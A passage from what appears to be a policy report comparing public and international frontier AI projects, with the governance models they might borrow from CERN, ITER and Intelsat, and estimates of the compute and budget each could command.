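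In October 2026 the Commission began asking companies and foundations to contribute in kind. The first pledges came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors can offer access to advanced models, computing time, software licences, data or training, and must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. Such contributions could help a biologist who needs a good model soon, but they give the EU no control over how a company like Google DeepMind trains it.

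The think tank CFG raised this problem before the Commission had settled its strategy. Its *Response to the call for evidence* argued that the slow adoption of AI in European science reflects a deeper lack of trustworthy AI made in Europe. RAISE mainly addresses the slow adoption. Its demand for ethical research is worthwhile, but it governs how scientists use AI, and a scientist can follow every rule of research ethics while using a model that nobody fully understands.

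Other European schemes pay private or academic teams to build models. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a contest to create at least three European frontier laboratories. The contest has €125 million for up to ten teams over 24 months, starting in July 2026, and each team can receive up to €27 million, according to the OECD. Ten full awards would cost €270 million, so SPRIND will have to drop most of the teams during the contest. If three receive the maximum, the other seven would share €44 million, or about €6 million each. SPRIND hopes each winner will then raise €1 billion. That is about 37 times the maximum award, so the investors will presumably expect to make the decisions.

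The European Commission is running its own contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to select one proposal for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion weights. It encourages a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the weights work on each fragment of text. If a tenth of them do, training takes about a tenth as much compute as it would if all of them did. The Commission says it wants the model to outperform the best existing systems, and a contest that ranks entries mainly by performance gives entrants the same reason to put less effort into safety as the market does.

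France and Germany are also working together outside EFAI. Elektroniknet's *DFKI und Inria gründen deutsch-französisches Zentrum für KI* reports that their public research institutes, Inria and DFKI, are founding a joint AI centre with a "Project Factory" meant to turn research into marketable applications more quickly. The centre is a multinational effort by middle-sized powers, but its purpose is commercial use.

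### The Genesis Mission

The US government already owns a large research system it can direct towards AI. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models on scientific data and build agents that propose hypotheses and automate experiments, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

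In December 2025 it announced $320 million of investments for the mission. Companies have since pledged far more, though not in cash. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were donating $2.4 billion in AI credits. Anthropic joined about seven months after Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Credits let researchers use a company's products up to a stated value, which the company usually calculates at its own prices. Serving those researchers may cost the company much less, particularly if it has spare capacity. The credits are therefore worth less than $2.4 billion in cash, which could also pay for other things, such as physicists' salaries.

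In October 2025 the department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. If all the chips ran all year, they would provide 876 million GPU-hours, nearly nine times what the EFAI states plan to offer. But companies would share the machine, so public researchers would get only part of that time.

Genesis's safeguards are mainly about security. The executive order requires the department to protect classified information, check its supply chains and meet federal cybersecurity standards. A laboratory with dangerous models needs these protections, but they do not make an AI agent pursue the goals its users intended. A system that plans and runs its own experiments could do harm even if nobody stole it. The mission's main purpose is to speed up science, with national security a close second.

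### Apertus

Only one of the main projects has so far released a complete general-purpose language model that outsiders can measure against commercial ones. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it on 2 September 2025. It has two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The training data came to 15 trillion text fragments in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the larger model took about

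6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Swiss AI Initiative, a network of more than 800 researchers, developed Apertus. The initiative has over 20 million GPU-hours a year on Alps, the national supercomputer, which is about a fifth of EFAI's planned allowance. The Swiss team published the model's weights, training code, intermediate versions and methods for assembling the data.

The developers compared the larger model, before its second phase of training, with company models of similar size on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Apertus averaged 67.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1, also with 70 billion weights, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, averaged 69.8%. Meta had trained its model on a similar amount of text, so the Swiss team, from two universities, got about as much out of its compute as one of the world's richest companies.

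Apertus also came late. It matched or slightly trailed Llama 3.1, from July 2024, and Qwen 2.5, from September 2024, which were 12 to 14 months old by then. Those models were themselves behind the frontier. On the day Meta released its 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, it also released a version with 405 billion weights that had used about six times as much compute. Apertus must therefore have been well over a year behind the best commercial models.

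Apertus compares even less well with models released around the same time. OpenAI had released GPT-5 less than four weeks earlier. By then the leading companies were using reinforcement learning to train models to work through long problems before answering. Apertus was not trained this way, and its developers reported that it did worse in mathematics and programming than comparable company models. The averages above hide much of this gap because they come mostly from short multiple-choice questions, which no longer distinguished the best models from good ones.

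Apertus could still suit a Swiss canton that wants to summarise documents in Romansh on its own computers. Whether it is a safety project depends on what "trustworthy" means. The developers meant mainly that the model is transparent and lawful. For example, they left out data from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect it, and tried to keep the model from memorising and reproducing its training text. Outsiders can check such claims, as a trustworthy model requires. But the claims concern how the team made the model, and a model trained on properly collected data can still confidently give the wrong drug dose. Apertus is probably more valuable to safety as a model for researchers to study. They can trace when in training a behaviour first appeared, and in which data. They cannot do this with a model they can reach only through a company's API.

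### LawZero, ARIA and Current AI

The projects with the clearest safety purpose are much smaller. LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropic donors and a team of around 15 in Montreal. It works solely on the non-agentic Scientist AI and has so far produced only research, including the formal argument about hidden goals. Governments did not supply most of its founding money and do not control it, so LawZero is non-commercial but not public. A charity can change direction faster than a consortium of states, but LawZero depends on a few donors, and no parliament can question its director.

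The UK government funds Safeguarded AI through its agency ARIA, which set aside £59 million for the programme. ARIA has no large laboratory of its own, so it pays outside mathematicians, programmers and engineers to work on the world models, proofs and test applications. This arrangement suits a problem that needs several kinds of expertise, and it avoids the cost of a frontier training run. The programme uses AI systems built by others to search for proofs, and its method does not require those systems to be trustworthy.

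Current AI, a fund with a broader purpose, was launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with commitments of $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce. Its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It supports open datasets, open-source tools and ways to hold AI systems accountable. A fund like this could pay for a medical dataset in a language that companies ignore, or for tools that let outsiders audit a model. Some of this is safety work, but most of it belongs with open models and services. The committed money may not all be spent, and $400 million divided among many grants will not pay for training a model near the frontier.

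### Public projects, safety projects and scale

The sums in the table are not comparable year for year, since some cover a pilot and others half a decade.

| Project | Main funders | Money and compute | What it produces | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Companies for most of the cash, seven states for computing time | Over €1 billion; 100 million GPU-hours a year planned | Nothing yet; operations due in 2027 | Not among the opening aims |
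| RAISE | European Commission, with pledges in kind | €107 million for the pilot | Training, and access to AI for scientists | Research ethics |
| Genesis Mission | US government, with company credits | $320 million announced in December 2025; $2.4 billion in credits | Scientific models, agents and a shared platform | Mainly security |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | About 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger model | Open language models | Transparency and lawful data |
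| LawZero | Philanthropists | About $30 million at launch | Theory and designs for non-agentic AI | The whole mission |
| Safeguarded AI | UK government, through ARIA | £59 million | Mathematics and software for verifying AI systems | The whole mission |
| Current AI | Governments, foundations and companies | $400 million committed | Grants for open data and tools | One purpose among several |

Apertus is the clearest example of a public AI project because public institutions funded it, built it and released it for free. Genesis also qualifies, although much of its technology is private. RAISE is public but builds little itself, and Current AI is a partnership. EFAI will qualify if the states deliver their computing time and keep control of the laboratory. Keeping control may be the harder condition to meet when companies provide most of the funding.

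Only LawZero and Safeguarded AI exist mainly to make AI safer, and of the two, only Safeguarded AI is public. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Hogarth chaired under its earlier name, is also public and works on serious risks, but it mostly tests and studies models that companies have built.

Safeguarded AI's budget of £59 million (a little under $80 million) is too small to reproduce a frontier training run. By the earlier estimate, reproducing a $1 billion run a year later would cost about $320 million in compute alone, about four times the programme's whole budget. ARIA doesn't need such a run for a narrow domain such as an electricity grid. But a government that wanted a safe general-purpose model would have to spend several times ARIA's budget for the programme, and no project in the table is doing so.

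EFAI could come closest. A fifth of its first €1 billion would be about twice what LawZero and Safeguarded AI combined had at the start, and would leave €800 million for everything else. Its members have a few months to reserve that share before the laboratory opens, and doing so will be harder once research groups have budgets to defend.

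## Choosing a legal form and members

EFAI has been promised money and computing time but is not yet a legal entity. The legal form its founders choose will determine who can defend a safety budget or halt a training run, and how easily the other members can overrule them. Founders of such projects tend to copy an older institution. Sastry and colleagues note that CERN, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, all needed equipment too expensive for universities and even for some countries, so governments pooled their money. A frontier AI project would have the same reason to pool money, but it would still have to decide how to share votes, contracts and results, which the older institutions did in very different ways.

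### CERN

In December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory to a conference in Lausanne. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, to support regional laboratories. Eleven states signed a provisional agreement in early 1952. Twelve signed the convention establishing CERN the following year, and it came into force in September 1954, almost five years after de Broglie's proposal.

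Seifert, who wrote an informal history of the founding, thinks the US backed it because a joint laboratory without nuclear reactors would bring West Germany back into European science and might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert admits that this account is pieced together from inferences. If it is right, even the usual example of disinterested cooperation needed help from a great power pursuing its own strategic interests.

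Each member state has one vote in CERN's governing Council, whatever it pays. Contributions follow national income:

a member's share of the bill = its national income ÷ the national income of all members.

CERN's 25 or so member states together contribute a little over 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Germany pays about a fifth of that and has one vote, the same as Estonia. CERN's Council appoints the Director-General, takes many important decisions by a two-thirds majority and admits new members only unanimously. The convention rules out work for military purposes and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, an AI laboratory would spend eight or nine times as much as CERN's members contribute.

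These rules suit a laboratory built around one slow-changing machine. The Council approved CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it started up in 2008 in a tunnel from the 1980s. CERN plans to run it into the 2040s. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so the members of an AI project would have to agree on a major purchase several times a decade. Particle physics also has little commercial or military value. Germany can accept being outvoted by smaller states because they cannot deprive it of anything it could have sold. A frontier model would be valuable as soon as it was finished, and a duty to publish would be dangerous if it covered the model's weights.

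CERN's funding method carries over better to an AI project. A formula sets what each member pays, so members don't have to argue over every budget. New members must stay for at least seven years, which is long enough to plan a safety programme that may produce no results in its first three years.

### ITER

ITER's seven members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. Under an agreement they signed in 2006, the EU bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The members contribute about 90% of this as parts for the reactor instead of money. Each member has its own agency, which orders the parts mostly from domestic companies. Governments liked this because they could spend at home and their industries would learn how to build a fusion reactor.

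The agreement gives every part a fixed value. If a magnet has a value of 100 units and costs 150 to make, the member that supplies it gets credit for 100 and pays the other 50 itself. This protects members from each other's cost overruns, but it also means nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost.

Parts made by different members then have to fit together. Europe and South Korea shared the work of making the nine steel sections of the reactor's main chamber. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some sections were too irregular to weld as planned, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the heat shields. Workers had to lift out a section they had already installed. ITER's central staff were responsible for the whole machine, but the factories had their contracts with the members' agencies. A management review in 2013 had already criticised slow decisions and weak central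 authority. The start date has slipped from 2016 to 2034, and the cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. In-kind supply explains only part of this, since nobody had built such a reactor before and the design was unfinished when the members signed.

EFAI will also depend on in-kind contributions, in its case computing time. An hour on one chip can replace an hour on another much more easily than a Korean steel section can replace a European one. If Finland's machine is late, a small experiment can run in Italy. Large training runs are harder to move because they need thousands of chips working together. EFAI's planned 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running day and night. Together, those chips could finish the 17-million-GPU-hour training run described earlier in about two months. If the seven states each hosted an equal share of the chips at a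 separate site, one site would need 14 months to finish the same run.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system, resembles an AI project more closely because it had a product people would pay for. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat's early arrangements as a model for developing artificial general intelligence. The US led in the technology and could have acted alone. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was planning its own system, but it would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted to reach poor countries before the Soviet Union did. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company over which the government had some influence. Two years later the US signed an interim agreement with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

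Britain published the agreement in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member owned a share of the satellites equal to its share of the cost, and had the same share of the votes. The negotiators based the shares on estimates of telephone traffic, which gave the US about 61%. (Forethought's figure is 60.1%, but that does not fit the minimum of 50.5% it gives for the US share.) Later members could hold at most 17% between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion to make room. The lowest the US could fall was therefore

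61% × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%,

so it would keep a majority whoever joined.

For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, prices and the type of satellite, the US also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members could not settle certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, so the European countries voting together could only delay the US on those matters. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

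COMSAT managed the system and bought satellites from competing manufacturers. It had to spread contracts among members according to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. The first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the signing, and by 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent.

In return for this favourable deal, the US had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement came into force in 1973 and is in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites and added an assembly of all member states. According to Forethought, the US could now cast no more than 40% of the weighted votes. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the US also gave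 up its veto, agreed that a Director General would take over COMSAT's tasks after six years, and let members set up regional systems. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from cables and other satellites had forced prices down.

A country that leads in AI might accept similar terms, since it would control the early decisions and share power only later. But it might refuse to share power when the terms required it, particularly if its lead had grown, whereas in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink.

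Votes in proportion to use would be a poor rule for a safety project, because the members that relied most on a model would have the most votes on whether to withdraw it and the most to lose if it were withdrawn. Satellites were also easier to share safely than AI models. A member could use a satellite for decades without being able to copy it, and armed forces that wanted secret communications built their own satellites. The same AI model might serve both a hospital and a military planner.

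### National laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and equipment of its 17 national laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them. The contractors include universities, non-profits and a Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia, which works on nuclear weapons. The department sets the mission, pays the costs and a fee, and can choose another contractor when the contract ends. The scientists work for the contractor, so civil service rules on hiring and pay do not apply to them directly.

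A government that already has national laboratories can start an AI project without a treaty, as the US did with the Genesis Mission. It also has staff who are used to doing secret and open research in neighbouring buildings, and guarded sites for them to work in. A new international body would find it hard to acquire either quickly.

Replacing the contractor is a weaker check than it sounds. The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1943. After a series of security and management failures, the Department of Energy put the contract out to tender, and a consortium took over in 2006. A second consortium replaced the first in 2018. The university was a partner in both, and most of the scientists stayed. The choice of contractor would be even narrower for a frontier AI project, because the organisations with the most experience of running a frontier AI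 laboratory are the companies whose incentives the project is supposed to avoid.

If one government owned the laboratory, foreign governments would have to trust it not to change the mission or shut them out. Stanford HAI (2022), a university AI institute, considered both federally funded research centres and bodies set up by two governments as possible forms for a multilateral laboratory. If two governments own a laboratory jointly, either can block a change of mission, but both must also agree on ordinary decisions unless they delegate them.

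### ARPA-type agencies

DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958 as ARPA, has almost no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager picks a difficult problem, pays universities and companies to work on it, and moves money away from teams that are not making progress. This approach helped produce the internet and satellite navigation. In 2024, DARPA's budget was $4.1 billion, while the EU's main fund for early-stage technology had €256 million.

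The UK's ARIA has adapted the model by putting most of the scrutiny at the start. A new programme director spends three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts, then works with wide freedom until the agreed review points. The Centre for Future Generations, which recommends the same procedure, concedes that it is too early to judge ARIA or Germany's SPRIND by their results.

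The freedom to stop work is valuable in AI, where a promising method can look outdated within a year. ITER's members could hardly change plans once their factories had started cutting steel. But managers can also stop too soon, as when ARPA let its speech recognition programme end in 1976 after five years, although one of the systems it had funded had largely met the targets. Safety research would often be vulnerable to being ended early too, since patient testing rarely produces anything that looks like a breakthrough. An agency that works through dozens of outside teams would also struggle to keep a model's weights secret.

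### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* takes more from ARPA than from CERN. CFG would give most open research to outside teams under programme directors and limit each programme to five to seven years. Sensitive work, such as cyber defence, would go to permanent teams at a secure central site. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of the computing and staff budget for fundamental research on making AI interpretable and reliable, because it expects that the money would otherwise gradually shift to work with quick results.

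The governing board would have one political representative from each member state. CFG considered appointing scientists and business leaders instead but thought governments would then exert their influence in secret. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model, but it would not handle daily management. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board. One would audit whether the project was keeping to its mission and publish some of its findings, and the other would check the project's safety and security rules.

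Votes would depend partly on what each member paid, and major decisions would need a supermajority. CFG does not give a formula. In an invented example with ten members, one pays 40% of the budget, two pay 15% each, and the seven smallest pay 30% between them.

| How members vote | Largest payer | Each middle payer | Seven small payers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, as at CERN | 10% | 10% | 70% |
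| In proportion to payment | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Half equally, half by payment | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |

If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, equal voting lets the seven small states decide everything, though they pay less than a third of the cost. Voting in proportion to payment lets the largest payer block any decision alone. Under the mixed rule, the largest payer would need at least one ally to block a decision.

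Requiring a supermajority favours caution only if the project needs that vote to go ahead. CFG's board would have to approve a major release, so a minority could block one. But if withdrawing a model already in use required a two-thirds vote of members, a minority could keep a dangerous system running. The blueprint does not specify the majority needed for a withdrawal, and a founding treaty should require only a small one.

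The blueprint's plan for tightening oversight as AI becomes more dangerous has another gap. The mission auditors would draft the plan in advance, with set triggers for new controls. One passage requires both the executive director and the board to approve it, so a director could weaken controls on the director's own office. Elsewhere, the board alone gives final approval, which is better.

Under CFG's proposal, the project would release models in three ways, depending on their risk. It would publish the weights of its early models and license the weights of more dangerous ones to vetted companies in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and sell access itself, and CFG suggests that the income could exceed the cost of the research programmes. This makes sense for security, but the most dangerous models would become the project's best source of revenue,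 so its managers would have a reason to keep selling access to them, as a company would.

For the legal form, CFG commissioned The Good Lobby to compare six existing institutions. The comparison favoured a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body under EU law that can take money from governments and companies, set its own pay and sell products. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys the EU's supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it has had trouble recruiting, which CFG blames on rules that EuroHPC's members chose and on confusion over who was in charge.

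The form is less suitable for Britain, Switzerland and Canada, the founding members CFG wants from outside the EU. Such countries join EuroHPC through the EU's research programmes. Britain and Switzerland both lost full access to those programmes for several years after 2020 because of political disputes that had little to do with science. Both stayed in CERN throughout, because their membership is based on CERN's own treaty. A treaty takes longer to set up, but it might be worth the wait for governments that have disputes with the EU.

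### A laboratory built for containment

CFG's design has to make Europe more competitive "from day one" and make AI trustworthy. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, focus on the dangers of very advanced AI. They compare a joint laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would develop the technology for itself. Their design also covers protection against leaks and plans for responding if advanced AI causes a global security threat.

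An earlier CIGI discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, describes a possible role for such a laboratory. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside the joint laboratory. Nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. To keep its exclusive role, the laboratory would need members with the power to stop everyone else from building or running very high-risk AI elsewhere.

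Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study Ebola and similar viruses. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, lower air pressure inside makes any leak flow inwards, and every experiment needs approval before it starts. An AI laboratory could likewise decide how much protection a training run needs before starting it, and could let safety staff refuse permission, whereas CFG's expert boards could only advise.

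AI models differ from viruses in two ways that weaken the comparison. Virologists know roughly how dangerous Ebola is before they handle it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they would have to choose containment measures based on a forecast. The members of an AI laboratory would also be paying for models they hoped to use outside it, whereas hardly anyone wants to take Ebola out of a laboratory.

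High-containment laboratories are also national institutions, and mostly answer to their own governments. The closest international example is the arrangement for storing smallpox virus. Only two laboratories, one in the US and one in Russia, may keep it, and World Health Organization inspectors visit both. The arrangement followed the disease's eradication, so no other country had to give up a valuable programme.

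### One state, a few allies or nearly everyone

A single government can start fastest because it can use its existing agencies and laws. It also has one system of security clearances and no partner to demand a share of the contracts. But foreign governments have no say in the project. An ally might worry about losing access, and a rival might take the project for a weapons programme and start its own.

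If frontier costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate CFG gives, they would rise about threefold in the ten months EuroHPC took to start, twelvefold in the two years between the COMSAT law and the Intelsat agreement, and nearly 400-fold in the almost five years CERN took. Such a trend is unlikely to last that long, but a budget negotiated at CERN's pace would still be badly out of date by the time the members ratified it. ITER took even longer, reaching a signed agreement 21 years after the US and the Soviet Union first proposed it in 1985.

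Small groups can negotiate faster. The US kept the 1964 Intelsat talks out of the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to insist on equal votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* similarly focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the US.

US allies would have more to bargain with than they did in 1964. Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on just one to three companies. The US cannot yet replace two of these companies, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore demand a better deal than Europe got in 1964, though the talks would probably take longer.

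Belfield suggests a US-led alliance in which partners would get limited access under strict security, and compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 aircraft. Allies helped pay for development and their companies competed for work, but the US kept control of the most sensitive software and removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. An AI partnership on these terms would be relatively secure, but its junior members would be paying for a system that they could not fully inspect and might lose access to.

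Near-universal membership would do most to reassure rivals, because they would be members themselves. Broad membership can survive bad relations, as it did at ITER, where Russia kept delivering parts after invading Ukraine in 2022. CERN, by contrast, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. But ITER's members are sharing a technology that is decades from making money, and they might be less willing to share an AI system that could soon find flaws in each other's defences.

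Each additional member with a copy of the weights is another possible source of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* members is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

This is about 10% for five members and 64% for fifty. CFG would therefore have two classes of membership. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and get cloud services and open research. Partial members could reasonably ask why they should trust decisions they can't vote on.

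The number of members also affects how often the project pauses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that it could pause before its next phase if any participating country raised serious safety or security concerns. If each member had an independent 5% chance of objecting, a phase would go ahead without a pause 77% of the time with five members and 8% of the time with fifty. Some pauses would be justified, and a project founded for safety ought to accept a few unnecessary ones. But a government with its own AI industry could object just to slow the project down. A pause that ends after a fixed period unless other members renew it would limit the damage, much as Intelsat's 60-day rule limited Europe's power to delay.

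Larger groups can raise more money, but governments usually want their contributions spent at home. The European Space Agency gives each member's companies contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. ITER gets a similar result by having members supply parts. Intelsat considered members' shares when awarding contracts only if bids were otherwise comparable. Intelsat's rule would suit AI best, since a project that had to buy inferior chips to please a member would fall behind. But the rule would disappoint most members, because much of the budget would go to a few foreign chip companies.

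Members would compete to host the computers and the staff. CFG would spread the open programmes and several computing centres among them, and keep the sensitive work at a central site. This would give more governments a reason to fund the project, but the country with the central site would have the most sensitive research on its territory, and its police could reach the machines. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France bar either state from interfering with its premises. An AI project could negotiate the same protection, but a host that believed the laboratory held a decisive military advantage would be strongly tempted to break the agreement.

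## Getting enough compute

The members first have to agree on how many chips to pay for, whoever hosts them. They can work this out from the size of the model they want to train. Published plans range from about 11,000 chips to the equivalent of 27 million, and a project that needs only 11,000 has many more ways to get them.

### Sizing a training run

Four numbers determine how large a training run can be:

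training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

The states behind EFAI plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40% of that, a year's allowance comes to

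100 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. EFAI's allowance for a whole year would cover about a third of that training run, which was nearly two years old when the laboratory was launched. EFAI's researchers would also need much of the year's computing time for experiments, and a run that takes a year is likely to be outdated before it finishes. If EFAI used all 11,400 chips for a single run of 100 days, it would reach 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 3.

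These results depend heavily on the chip. A speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about right for Nvidia's H100 when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. The compute promised in the Élysée communiqué is measured in hours, and an hour on a new chip can deliver several times as much as an hour on an old one. With chips 2.5 times as fast as the H100, the yearly allowance would be 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost enough to train Grok 3. Calculating with less precise 8-bit numbers, which the H100 does twice as fast, would double it again. With chips a third as fast as the H100, the allowance would fall below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. EFAI's managers would be wise to have the states specify the chips before signing anything.

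It is harder to compare the allowance with the largest runs of late 2026, because developers do not always disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group that published Berg and Ho's estimate, found that the compute in the largest runs had been growing 4.6-fold a year. If that trend has continued since Grok 3, the largest run in December 2026 would take about

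4 × 10²⁶ × 4.6^(22/12) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This is about 45 times EFAI's yearly allowance on H100s. It is an extrapolation over 22 months, so the true ratio could easily be 20 or 100.

### Turning a spending gap into a lag

Because training a model to a fixed level gets cheaper every year, a project's budget also determines its lag. Suppose the leading developers spend *R* times as much on training as the project does, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *L* years it has fallen by *g*^*L*, and the project can afford the model once *g*^*L* equals *R*. The lag in years is therefore

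*L* = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula and the values below are the author's own illustration, not a published forecast.

| Spending gap (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 2 | Lag if *g* = 3.2 | Lag if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 30 | 4.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.0 years | 2.9 years |

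The middle column matches the estimate that Ho and colleagues cite, a tenfold fall every two years. If EFAI tried to train a general-purpose model, which it may well not do, a 45-fold gap would put it a little over three years behind at that rate. The lag grows slowly as the gap widens, so closing the last year or two accounts for most of the expense.

The price of using a model can fall much faster than *g*, and people often confuse the two. Juijn and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, cost users 100 to 200 times less than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and seemed to perform about as well. A hundredfold fall in 16 months is more than thirtyfold a year. Setting *g* to 30 would put a project facing a gap of 30 only one year behind, compared with nearly three in the middle column. Juijn and colleagues add that OpenAI first had to build larger models to make such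 an efficient one. The price of the small model does not include that expense, which a public project starting from nothing would have to bear in some form.

The formula also assumes that the project learns the methods that make training cheaper. If companies keep their best methods secret, *g* will be lower for the project than for them. And the gap will widen if the project's budget stays flat. Epoch AI puts the growth in spending on the largest training runs at about threefold a year. With *g* = 3.2, that adds

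ln(3) ÷ ln(3.2) ≈ 0.94 years

to the lag for each successive year's frontier models. A government that approves a fixed sum for five years, as EFAI's founders plan to do with computing time, should expect to fall further behind unless commercial spending slows down.

### An American project on the scale of Apollo

Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run the US could manage by the end of 2027 if it treated AI as a national emergency. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US national income, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo programme took about 0.8%, or $244 billion, and they based their estimate on this larger figure.

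Their calculation assumes three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going on hardware. In 2025 each dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of H100 capacity. They expected this to improve by 30% a year, so the three years together would buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² ≈ 4 times as much as the first year alone. The project would then use all the chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, with 8-bit numbers doubling their speed:

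0.8 × 4 × $244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

They also estimated supply by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. This gave the US hardware equal to 27 million H100s, which they thought could deliver about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3. The headline figure seems more accurate, because putting 27 million chips into the formula with the same assumptions gives 1.9 × 10²⁹.

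Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. Governments might start such a project only because of a war over Taiwan, which would also interrupt the chip supply. A sudden order of this size would raise prices. Engineers also increase the size of training runs gradually, and the trial runs take time no matter how many chips are available. They suggest that skipping intermediate sizes partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected. A run 500 times larger than any before it would be a much bigger jump.

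Nobody started the project in 2025, so its deadline is now unrealistic. On the same assumptions, spending $244 billion in 2027 alone would buy about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The Department of Energy's planned 100,000-chip machine at Argonne is tiny by comparison.

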